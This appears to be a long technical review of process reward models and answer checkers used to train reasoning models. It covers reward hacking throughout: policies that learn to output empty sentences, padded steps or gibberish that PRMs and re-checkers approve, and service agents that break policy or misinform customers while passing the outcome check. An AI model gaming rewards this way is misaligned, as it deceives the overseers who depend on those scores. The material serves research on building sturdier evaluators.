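Process evaluators are often given the answer key. Yeadon and colleagues tested the effect of this by having eight models judge the physics solutions, first without the correct answer and then with it. Providing the correct answer raised the share of bad solutions the models caught by 30 percentage points when the solution's own answer was wrong. When the solution's answer was right but its reasoning contained an error, the share caught did not improve and may have fallen, even though the prompt warned that a right answer does not imply sound reasoning.

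Yeadon and colleagues then took solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the judges that those answers were correct. The judges' flagging rate was 66 points lower than when they were given the true answer, and well below the rate when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a judge had located the first error exactly when working without an answer. When it was told that the wrong answer was correct, it passed the solution in 98 of those cases.

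A process evaluator that sees the answer key behaves partly as an outcome evaluator, and it becomes less likely to disagree with the answer check in the cases where disagreement would be most informative. It can also inherit the key's mistakes. Of the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a wrong or physically defective reference answer. They recommend testing judges both with and without the answer, and reporting results separately for solutions whose answers are right. Those separate results are the relevant measure for a judge meant to catch right answers reached by flawed reasoning, because a judge that only compared answers would have scored 89% on their dataset, averaged over sound and unsound solutions, without catching any.

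## Training a model on step scores alone while its accuracy stays near zero

A policy trained on PRM rewards can raise its step scores while almost never reaching a right answer, the opposite of a policy that earns reward from an answer check despite bad reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) produced an extreme case. They used GRPO to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the competition problems of AIME 2024, with a PRM as the only source of reward. They checked answers against the key only to record accuracy.

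### How step scores become one reward

The researchers turned the step scores into one reward per rollout, using a different rule for each of their two PRMs. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and its reward was the score of the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first wrong step, and its reward was the lowest score of any step:

$$R_{\text{Skywork}} = r_n \qquad\qquad R_{\text{Qwen}} = \min(r_1,\dots,r_n)$$

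A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 would earn 0.8 under the first rule and 0.3 under the second.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who built the Qwen PRM, explain in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* why the rule for combining step scores should depend on the PRM. If each score estimates the chance that the solution will succeed, the last score already takes the earlier steps into account and can be used alone. If each score is the probability that its own step is correct, the minimum or the product makes more sense, because a single bad step can spoil the solution. Their tests on choosing among finished solutions supported this.

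A rule that ranks finished solutions well can still create a bad incentive in training. The last-step rule rewards the policy for making the ending look promising. The minimum rule favors short responses that claim very little, because each extra step can lower the score.

### Two training runs

With the Skywork PRM, the mean reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3% to 4%. The Skywork score is supposed to be a probability of success, so a mean of 0.8 should correspond to about 80% accuracy. The policy had learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions.

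With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." A PRM that checks for mistakes doesn't penalize this sentence because it contains none. GRPO can't recover from this point because it learns from differences in reward, and the rewards are identical.

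The Qwen PRM performs well by ordinary standards. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues report an average F1 of 73.5 for it on ProcessBench, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o. But that benchmark consists of genuine attempts at a problem, and a policy in training can produce very different text.

Tiwari and colleagues' tests on existing solutions help to explain the collapse. When they changed the numbers in a question but left the solution as it was, the Qwen PRM's score fell by 0.85 on average. When they removed the question, it fell by only 0.07. So the PRM penalises steps that contradict the question, but it can score steps highly with almost no reliance on having a question. The researchers conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers", which seems too strong given how far the score fell when the numbers changed. Their narrower explanation, that PRMs check individual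 steps but not whether the steps make progress towards an answer, fits better. In a separate experiment, the researchers searched directly for text that would inflate the scores of flawed solutions, and found it easily for the small Skywork PRM but not for the Qwen one.

### How much of the gain was wording

The Skywork policy might have been reasoning better without quite reaching the right answers. To test this, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it had not trained on, without changing the mathematics. If the PRM was rewarding better reasoning, the scores should have stayed the same.

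| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Mean Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the mean score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that:

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 43\%$$

Rewording might lower any solution's score a little, but it lowered the scores that the larger, 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM gave ordinary solutions by only 0.02 on average, far less than 0.169. Rewording the untrained policy's solutions and scoring them with the same 1.5-billion-parameter PRM would have been a closer comparison.

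Wording accounted for 43% of the gain. The other 57% can't be assumed to reflect better mathematics, because rewording leaves the length of a solution, the number of steps and the claims in them largely unchanged, and the policy could have learned to exploit any of these. Some of the 57% may be real partial progress, but there is no sign of it in the accuracy on the training problems.

The experiment was limited to one small policy, two PRMs and a set of problems that the policy could hardly ever solve. The policy therefore had little chance to raise its score through better mathematics, and little to learn except the PRM's weaknesses. The experiment also had no comparison run with the answer check as the reward, though the policy would probably have learned little from one, since almost no rollout would have earned a reward.

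### When the policy can solve the problems

Training on step scores goes better at first when the problems are not too hard for the model. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset, using a PRM and a rule that approximates the minimum step score. The model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 39.5 to 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 it reached when rewarded by an answer check. It also reached a given accuracy in about 30% as many training steps as with the answer check.

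The PRM-only run then failed at step 270. The PRM reward rose while the answer check, which the researchers logged but did not use, dropped sharply. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that their PRM reads from left to right, so its score for a step cannot account for the missing solution after it. They saw this failure in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone.

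This pattern is called over-optimisation, meaning that the proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward has peaked. The earlier gain still has value, but the 49.3 comes from the best checkpoint saved during training, and someone had to measure accuracy to identify it.

The rule for combining step scores affects how soon the failure occurs. Reinforcement learning usually adds up the rewards from all later steps, and when Cheng and colleagues did this, training collapsed by step 25. The policy learned to write plans without carrying them out, because planning steps scored well while attempting a solution risked errors.

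An older experiment shows the same weakness of adding up scores. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added PRM scores to the reward for a right answer. One problem asked for the tenth term of a sequence. The policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Solve", which scored 0.93, then single words and an emoji. Even the step "nothing" scored 0.13. The rollout's total was 146.42, compared with 1 for a right answer. The researchers proposed two repairs. One caps each step's reward at zero, so steps can only lose points. The other uses the difference between neighbouring scores as the reward, so most of the terms cancel and extra steps add little.

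Averaging the scores removes the reward for length as such, but padding can still pay. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, show that adding m steps to a solution of k steps changes the average by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{added}}-\bar r)$$

where the two averages are those of the added and the original steps. Five steps that average 0.6 become ten that average 0.75 if the policy adds five restatements worth 0.9 each. When the researchers inserted redundant steps into existing solutions, the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM rose by more than a tenth in 47.6% of cases.

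| Rule for combining scores | Cheap way to raise the reward | What researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Add any step with a positive score | Needless steps (Gao and colleagues); plans without solutions (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Average | Add steps that score above the average | Higher scores after padding, in a test without training (Shihab and colleagues) |
| Minimum | Write very little and claim nothing | One opening sentence (Tiwari and colleagues); "Thank you." (Cheng and colleagues) |
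| Last step | Make the ending look promising | Elaborate wrong solutions (Tiwari and colleagues) |

The incentive can already be present in a PRM's training data. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, examined about 84,000 responses to 5,750 questions, with each step labeled +1 or −1. They added the step labels to the reward for a right answer and looked for the response with the highest total on each question. They found that 3.2% of all responses were wrong but had the highest total, and another 44.8% were right but had a lower total than the highest. The second figure is inflated as a measure of the problem because it includes right responses that scored below another right response with more good steps.

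One of the researchers' corrections subtracts a rollout's average step score from each of its steps. The adjusted scores always add up to zero, so they can shift credit between steps but cannot raise a long wrong response's total above a right one's. The correction works only alongside an answer check, and they tested it on the dataset without training a policy.

### Misjudging unfamiliar solutions

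A PRM can also mislead when no policy is training against it. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write five candidates for each step and used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to pick one. This helped ordinary mathematical models, in some cases by more than 70% in relative terms. It did not help the three reasoning models, which think at length before answering, and lowered their accuracy by up to 14%.

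The researchers then looked inside the PRM for features, or patterns of internal activity, that respond mainly to text from reasoning models. They found 50, of which 40 responded to formatting such as white space and punctuation. That fits their view that the PRM judges these solutions by style. But they selected features that distinguish this text from another kind, and formatting is one of the most obvious differences between the two. The count also does not show how much those 40 features affect the scores.

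Joo and Klabjan (2026) prove in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* that as reasoning gets longer, hopeless partial solutions become more likely to receive a very high score by chance. A search that always keeps the highest-scoring partial solution tends to keep these. They instead choose steps that still look good if the scores are somewhat wrong, which improved PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average.

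### Watching the score and the accuracy together

The most direct safeguard, which both Tiwari and Cheng used, is to check answers during training but leave the results out of the reward. This involves recording the mean PRM score and the accuracy at regular intervals, preferably on held-out problems as well, and comparing how each has changed since the start. The difference between the score and the accuracy is hard to interpret unless the PRM's score is meant to be a probability of success. A rising score is the clearest warning when accuracy is falling, but it also needs an explanation when accuracy is flat, especially after many training steps.

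*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an automatic rule for training with learned reward models. The rule stops a run when the held-out score has fallen twice in a row. In the paper's simulations, 98% of the runs it stopped were cases of reward hacking, and it caught 99% of such cases. Stopping after one fall was too sensitive to noise, and a rule that waited for four almost never took effect. Testing after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, whereas testing after every 30% saved less than 1%.

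Those results are probably too favourable, because the researchers generated the training curves. In every simulated case of hacking, the held-out score rose to a peak and then declined, which is the pattern the rule is meant to detect. Accuracy in the Skywork run never rose far enough to decline clearly, so the rule might not have stopped the run.

Another option is to track the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over recent rollouts. *Better Call Reward* (2026) did this for a legal reasoning model and found that the correlation was near zero and often negative. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. The correlation can reveal a problem before the averages diverge much. It would have helped little in the AIME runs, however, because almost every answer was wrong and the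 true reward hardly varied.

Any of these monitors can be too slow. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, which combined a PRM with an answer check, long and repetitive responses began to pass the answer check at step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365. Saving checkpoints often is therefore as important as measuring often, since the useful policy may come from shortly before a monitor detects the problem.

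### When accuracy is costly to measure

Outside mathematics, an expert may have to judge each result, but a modest random sample is enough to detect a large failure. With 100 judged results, the margin of error on the accuracy is at most about 10 percentage points, so a fall from 50% to 20% would be obvious, but a fall from 50% to 45% would not.

Training can also use a few true answers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on GSM8K with a reward based on how likely a language-model judge was to answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose above 90% at first, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions became full of phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging four judges did not prevent the collapse. Showing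 the judge the true answer on 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and showing it on 1% worked nearly as well.

It is surprising that 1% was enough. This may be because the reward was the logarithm of the judge's probability of "Yes", which penalises a confident "No" heavily, so a few checked problems could outweigh many small gains from empty phrases. The result may not hold for rewards that run from 0 to 1. However, Cheng and colleagues stabilised their training with true answers for 10% of problems, which produced their best model, with an average of 53.3.

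The policy's own majority answer is a poor substitute for an answer key. *ScalePRM* (2025) treated the most common answer among 16 solutions as correct. Training this way worked about as well as training with true answers at first, but it collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

Some warning signs can be detected without reference answers. Rising step counts would have exposed Gao and colleagues' policy, and identical responses would have exposed the one that wrote only an opening sentence. The rewording test doesn't need reference answers either, since one can reword a sample of rollouts at intervals and check whether the loss in score is growing. However, it would miss the policy that wrote only an opening sentence, because that sentence is just as empty after rewording.

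### Repairing the labels a PRM learns from

These measures all leave the PRM unchanged. Some of its wrong approvals come from its training labels, and better labels can reduce them. Agrawal (2026) points out in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that even a wrong solution usually has many correct steps before its first serious error. Positive labels therefore outnumber negative ones, and a PRM trained on them in the usual way too often approves steps that read well.

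The labels may also be wrong. To avoid paying for human labels, developers often use Monte Carlo estimation, in which a language model completes the solution several times from each step being labeled. In Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' version, a step counts as correct if at least one of eight completions reaches the right answer. But a completion can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a correct one.

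Their fix adds a second labelling method, in which a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judges the steps of each solution directly. A solution stays in the training data only if both methods agree on where the first error is. Monte Carlo estimation relies on final answers and the language model judges the reasoning, so the filter cross-checks an outcome evaluator against a process evaluator. The filter kept about 40% of 860,000 samples.

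| Source of the step labels | Samples | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| Both, where they agree | about 40% of 860,000 | close to the judge's result |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 |

Filtering clearly improved on the Monte Carlo labels. It only matched the judge's labels, but the PRM needed less data. The team used this filter to build the released Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which found the error in 53.9% of ProcessBench solutions that had a right answer and a faulty step. A PRM trained on human labels found it in 38.2%.

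This PRM also gave full marks to an empty opening sentence, and agreement filtering is unlikely to prevent that. A model that can solve the problem will still solve it after "let's solve this problem step by step", so Monte Carlo estimation labels the sentence correct. A judge looking for errors finds none, so the two methods agree and the label stays in the training data.

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the filter also discards long chains of reasoning. In tests on subjects beyond mathematics, this hurt PRMs that write out their own reasoning, because the solutions they had to judge were longer than those they had learned from.

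*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to filter the training data for ThinkPRM, a PRM of this kind. Each training example is a written check of a solution, with a verdict on each step. The process filter kept a check only if every verdict matched the human step labels. The outcome filter kept a check if its last verdict matched whether the solution's answer was right. The process filter left 65,000 examples and the outcome filter 128,000, but the PRM trained on the smaller set was substantially better at guiding a search for solutions. The outcome filter lets through checks that misjudge several steps but end with the right verdict, much as grading solutions only by their answers lets through those with flawed steps.

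That comparison does not show whether ThinkPRM would be harder for a policy to exploit during training. *ScalePRM* is somewhat encouraging because it trained a policy on scores from a PRM that reasons in writing. The policy averaged 41.13% on MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems, compared with 38% for training on true answers and 34% for a similar PRM that judged steps without written reasoning. But before it collapsed, Cheng and colleagues' policy also did slightly better than its counterpart trained on true answers, so a good result at one stage of training does not rule out a later failure.

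## Correct work that the answer check rejects

In the runs above, the PRM wrongly passed work that the answer check correctly rejected. A process-only pass can also occur when the policy solves the problem but the program that compares its answer with the key fails to recognise the answer as correct. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on a large training set.

Researchers had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write four solutions to each of more than 250,000 problems from the Big-Math-RL-Verified dataset. Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in reinforcement learning, rejected about 226,000 responses that gave a final answer in the required format. Two language models then compared each rejected answer with the key, and the researchers counted a rejection as wrong only if both models marked the answer correct. About 87,000 rejections, or 38.5%,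 were wrong by this standard. The researchers reviewed 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the models on only one.

The checker was wrong in 38.5% of its rejections, but it rejected a much smaller share of all correct answers. Four solutions to each of 250,000 problems make about a million responses, so the checker accepted at most about 775,000. If nearly all of those were right, it rejected about 87,000 of 860,000 correct answers, or 10%. The true share is probably a little higher because some responses gave no answer in the required format.

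That estimate fits the results of *From Accuracy to Robustness*, in which Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on solutions by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as the truth after confirming that these agreed closely with human verdicts. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct. But the checkers rejected many correct answers, especially in general science.

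| Checker | Recall in mathematics (mean of four datasets) | Recall in general science |
|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Recall also fell as the models writing the solutions became stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that strong models solve more of the complex problems, whose answers are harder for rules to match.

### Why checkers miss correct answers

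A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from the response, puts it into a standard form, and checks whether it matches the answer key. Any of these steps can fail. The last two examples below come from Huang and colleagues, and the rest come from Xu and colleagues.

| Kind of difference | Answer key | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Language | 1,3 | 1 and 3 |
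| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expression | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Equivalent expression | The number of ways to choose 4 items from n | n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 |
| Units | π/4 | 45° |

Language was the most common cause of these rejections in Xu and colleagues' data, followed by formatting and notation. Algebra software can verify that 2^(−2/3) equals 1/∛4, but not that "odd" means the same as "any odd number of participants".

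Whether an answer is correct can be debatable. Xu and colleagues' categories treat 1.3% as a match for 1.27%, though many examiners would reject it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *CompassVerifier* that an equivalent expression is wrong if the problem asks for a simplified one. A model that answers 12/36 when asked to simplify 12/36 has the right value but has not done the task, so a checker sometimes needs the question as well as the answer key.

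Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoids most of these judgement calls by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so any rejection is a false negative and no judge is needed. The four checker configurations accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them, both from the Math-Verify library, disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. In Math-Verify's default LaTeX configuration, white space and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and an extra full stop or line break was often enough to cause a rejection.

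Real responses contain these variations less often than Xin's test set does, so the audit is better at locating faults than at estimating how often they matter. These faults also explain why two papers can report different accuracies for the same model. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the method of extracting answers can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

Xin also found that one checker crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the rewrites but was correct on all the rest. Training code that treats these failures as rejections turns them into false negatives. The same checker also produces false positives. It accepts numbers within 0.01% of the key, so it accepted every off-by-one answer when the key was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000. A test on AIME problems would not expose this, because their answers stop at 999.

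### Wrong keys and over-strict tests

Even a perfect comparison with the answer key can reject correct work if the key is incomplete or wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined a dataset that earlier researchers had built from a model's supposedly wrong answers. At least 16.4% of those answers were right. For 9.0% of the dataset, the key listed only some of the valid answers. The rest of the 16.4% were equivalent to the key's answer, but the checker had failed to match them.

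Answer keys are often worse when questions are ambiguous. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of plain-language questions and the database queries that answer them. One researcher proposed corrections, another checked them, and a third settled conflicts. This process corrected 372 of the examples, or 62%. Five models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

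In programming, the equivalent fault is a test that checks for something the task didn't specify. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which models fix real software issues and unit tests check the result. OpenAI created it partly because the original benchmark's tests were often too specific and could reject correct solutions (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). OpenAI later audited the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks still had tests that reject working solutions (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). According to The Decoder, a technology news site, these tests require particular implementation details or check functions that the task does not mention.

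The Decoder gives 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark, but it applies only to the audited tasks. The audit therefore found faulty tests in about 16% of the benchmark:

$$0.276 \times 0.594 \approx 0.16$$

The benchmark's other tasks may also have overly strict tests, but models pass those tasks more often, so the effect on scores is probably smaller. Among the tasks that strong models keep failing, more had faulty tests than sound ones. As models improve, faulty tests will cause a growing share of their remaining failures.

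### What wrong rejections do to training

Suppose four of eight rollouts solve a problem but the checker accepts only two of them. GRPO then gives the other two correct solutions the same advantage as the failures, −0.58 instead of +1, so training discourages correct reasoning because of how the policy wrote its answer. If the checker accepts none of the four, the group provides no learning signal.

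Xu and colleagues found both effects when they trained Qwen2.5-7B. On average, about 20% of rollouts were correct but rejected. Early in training, Prime Verifier accepted no rollouts on about 50% of problems, while the two language models accepted none on about 35%. The gap later narrowed. By the end, nearly half of the problems had had at least one correct rollout rejected. This count is cumulative, so its rise does not show that the checker was getting worse.

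The paper also offers a proof that wrong rejections reduce how much the policy changes in each update. The proof relies on an unstated assumption that the gap between the success rates with and without wrong rejections stays the same from one step to the next, so the measurements are better evidence than the theorem.

### Re-examining only what the checker rejects

To catch correct answers that the check rejects, Xu and colleagues use TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It takes the problem, the answer key and the policy's final answer, and outputs "True" or "False". The training program runs it only when Prime Verifier rejects an answer, which adds about 6% to the time per step. A version that wrote out its reasoning before answering performed about as well but lengthened the training run from 19 hours to 54.

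TinyV does not read the policy's working, so it is a second outcome evaluator. It can recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar form, but it has no independent evidence that an answer key is wrong.

The table compares Qwen2.5-7B after training with and without the repair.

| Benchmark | Prime Verifier alone | With TinyV | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64 | 68.68 | +10.04 |
| MATH-500 | 72.40 | 73.40 | +1.00 |
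| OlympiadBench | 31.65 | 32.40 | +0.75 |
| AMC | 44.58 | 43.37 | −1.21 |
| Average | 51.82 | 54.46 | +2.64 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that the researchers selected because each had triggered a wrong rejection. Without it, the average gain is only 0.18 points. The AMC scores are consistent with a set of 83 questions, so the drop there amounts to one question.

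The HardVerify-Math gain may well be real, since these are the problems on which the policy had been losing rewards for correct answers. But language models both graded that benchmark and labelled TinyV's training data, so some of the gain could come from wrong answers that both the graders and the labellers accepted. The results for a second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, are more reassuring. Its average rose from 57.17 to 59.97, and it still rose by 1.6 points with HardVerify-Math excluded.

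Huang and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which a small general-purpose reasoning model re-examined answers that the Hugging Face checker rejected. The policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3, but training took 25.7% longer. In general science, re-checking with a model trained to verify answers raised the score on a set of expert-written questions from 41.4% to 45.0%. A larger gain would be expected there because the rule-based checker misses more than half of the correct answers.

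When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only on problems with easily checked answers, it scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math, below both versions in the table. These were a different set of problems that differed in more than answer format, so the format may not fully explain the lower score.

### Most disputed answers are wrong

Despite these results, another evaluator's approval is probably not enough reason to overrule the answer check. Gupta and Joshi report that in the data behind *CompassVerifier*, the answers on which verifiers disagreed were mostly incorrect. They take this as a sign that language-model judges approve too often.

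Liu and colleagues started with more than 1.3 million responses and discarded those on which three language models agreed. For some mathematics datasets, they also counted Math-Verify's verdict. A stronger model then judged the disputed responses with several different prompts, and people labelled most of those still in dispute. The resulting test set has about two correct answers for every three incorrect ones. The researchers filtered and balanced the set, so this ratio is not a natural rate, and most of the verdicts used in the filtering came from language models. The ratio is therefore weak evidence about cases in which a rule rejects an answer and a language model approves it.

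The two studies of rule-based checkers provide more direct evidence for the same conclusion. Even in Xu and colleagues' data, 61.5% of rejections were not shown to be wrong. Huang and colleagues tested their re-checkers on answers that the Hugging Face checker had not accepted, and included a baseline that approves at random. That baseline's precision equals the share of correct answers in the set, which was 17% on average and 7% on the DeepScaleR dataset.

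As with a judge that looks for flawed solutions, a re-check is less trustworthy when the cases it looks for are rare. Let b be the share of rejected answers that are right, s the share of those that the re-check approves, and f the share of wrong answers that it approves. The share of its approvals that are right is

$$\frac{bs}{bs+(1-b)f}$$

With invented rates of s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the results are:

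| Source of the rejected answers | Right answers among them | Share of re-check approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 38.5% | 92% |
| Huang and colleagues, average | 17% | 79% |
| Huang and colleagues, DeepScaleR | 7% | 58% |

The same re-check is useful in the first row but barely better than a coin toss in the last. Rejections should therefore stand by default, and anyone adding a re-check should first estimate b on their own data.

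### Deciding which evaluator is wrong

A useful first step is to check whether the rejected answer differs from the key in value or only in form. Removing stray punctuation and rerunning the comparison settles many cases with little effort. A different kind of checker can settle more, such as a program that evaluates both expressions numerically or a language model that compares the answers in light of the question. Another configuration of the same library is a weaker test because the two configurations share much of their code.

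If the answer and the key have different values, comparing them can't show that the key is wrong. A process evaluator helps most in this case. If it reads the working without seeing the key and finds no error, the key is worth checking. Often this can be done by substituting the answer into the problem to see whether it meets the conditions. Otherwise somebody has to solve the problem again.

Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro find every valid answer to each problem. Math-Verify compared each disputed answer with this list, and GPT-5 re-examined any that did not match. Zhu and Kang then read 100 random cases, revised GPT-5's instructions to address its mistakes, and repeated the review on a new sample. They found no mistakes in the last 100 cases, so GPT-5's error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence.

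This procedure is less suitable for correcting rewards for two reasons. First, Zhu and Kang wanted a dataset of wrong answers, so they only lost an example when they mistook a wrong answer for a right one. In training, the same mistake rewards a wrong answer. Second, they showed GPT-5 Pro the existing key. In the experiments described earlier, Yeadon and colleagues found that judges often defer to a wrong answer when told it is correct, so it is safer to solve the problem again without the key.

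Agreement among rollouts is tempting evidence because training already produces it. If 14 of 16 rollouts reach an answer that the key rejects, the key looks suspicious. But rollouts from one policy share its misconceptions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems. Suppose that 2% of the keys are wrong and the majority answer is wrong on 26% of problems. Even if the majority is right every time the key is wrong, only about 7% of the conflicts between them are the key's fault:

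$$\frac{2}{2+26}\approx 7\%$$

If a policy's majority answer is wrong on only 2% of problems, the same calculation gives 50%. Agreement is therefore a good way to choose which answer keys to review, especially when unrelated models reach the same answer, but it doesn't justify changing a reward automatically.

Human reviewers can then concentrate on what remains, as in Liu and colleagues' procedure. Their annotators could also mark a response as invalid, for example because the question was ambiguous or the answer key was wrong. This option is useful in training because removing a defective problem is better than guessing which verdict to reward. Reward signals can also contradict each other, as a later section describes for the customer-service benchmark tau-bench.

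For code, a reviewer can check whether the failing test follows from the task description and whether independently written solutions also fail it. Using a language model to write replacement tests is risky. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of such tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

When the answer key or a test turns out to be wrong, it is best to correct it in the dataset. The ordinary check then gives every later rollout the right reward without using a language model.

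### Why a re-check creates new false positives

A re-check that sees only rejected answers can turn a rejection into an approval but never the reverse. If the rule-based checker has a false positive rate ρ⁺ and a false negative rate ρ⁻, the combined rates are

$$\rho^+_{\text{new}}=\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+)f \qquad\qquad \rho^-_{\text{new}}=\rho^-(1-s)$$

where s and f are again the re-check's approval rates for right and wrong answers among those the checker rejected. The false negative rate can only fall and the false positive rate can only rise. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of Huang and colleagues' mathematics datasets, adding a small reasoning model to the Hugging Face checker raised recall from 0.877 to 0.903 but lowered precision from 0.988 to 0.954.

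Those figures describe ordinary attempts at a problem. During training, a policy can learn to exploit the re-check's wrong approvals, which makes them more harmful than random errors. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their re-checker on labelled examples, which raised both its precision and its recall on the rejected answers. When they trained a policy with it, the reward surged after about 450 steps while correctness, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or long strings of gibberish. The rule-based checker correctly rejected these answers, which sent them to the re-checker, and the re-checker approved them. At its best checkpoint, the policy averaged 55.6, compared with 57.3 for a policy trained with the re-checker before fine-tuning.

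The re-checker that worked better was also easy to fool. It approved 23.6% of the meaningless symbols that the researchers tried as answers. They suspect that the policy was too weak to discover this. A verifier that gives its verdict directly, without writing out any reasoning, was much harder to fool and stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout training. TinyV also gives its verdict directly, which is encouraging, but Gupta and Joshi point out that its false positive rate is unreported. Half of its training examples were correct answers, a higher share than either study found among real rejections, which may make it too lenient.

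Simple rules, such as refusing to re-examine an answer that contains no words or numbers, can block the crudest exploits. Tracking how often the re-check overturns a rejection also helps. A sudden rise suggests that the policy has found a weakness in the re-check, but it can also mean that the policy is solving more problems with awkward answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that wrongly approved answers cannot in general be detected from the observations available during training. Someone has to judge correctness separately, and the overturned rejections are the best place to look because they include every false positive that the re-check adds. Moya and colleagues also use such audits to correct the training signal. Their correction makes wrongly approved answers less likely and correct ones more likely, provided it is strong enough to outweigh the reward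 for the errors.

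## Customer-service agents that finish the task by breaking the rules

Outcome evaluators can also approve bad work because they check only the result. In customer service, that result is a set of records, which can be correct even if the agent misinformed the customer or ignored company policy. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often this happens on tau-bench, a benchmark in which language models act as service agents for an airline and an online shop.

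In tau-bench, a second language model plays the customer. The agent receives tools for looking up and changing records, and a written policy that sets out, for example, which tickets customers can cancel. After the conversation, a program compares the final database with the one the expected actions would have produced. Some tasks also require the agent to give the customer certain information. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version that lets tasks add other criteria, such as plain-language statements that must be true of the conversation.

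*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that some tools are designed to carry out any well-formed request, even one that the policy forbids, so the agent has to apply the rules itself. A database check catches only violations that change the final records. It misses violations such as giving a customer a false departure time or improperly offering compensation.

### Six checks and a gate

Cao and colleagues at the travel-technology company Amadeus ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task. GPT-5 then served as the process evaluator. It received the policy, the task's expected outcome and the full transcript, including tool outputs, and gave a pass or fail on several checks. Six of those checks are relevant here, four on integrity and two on the interaction with the customer. The examples come from the airline episodes.

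| Check | What it asks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance (pc) | Did the agent's actions follow the rules? | Offers a $100 certificate to an ineligible customer |
| Policy faithfulness (pf) | Did it state the rules correctly? | Invents a 48-hour window for free cancellation |
| Execution consistency (ec) | Did its claims match its actions? | Agrees to transfer the customer but never does |
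| Data faithfulness (df) | Did it report data correctly? | Says that a flight at 23:00 leaves at 5 p.m. |
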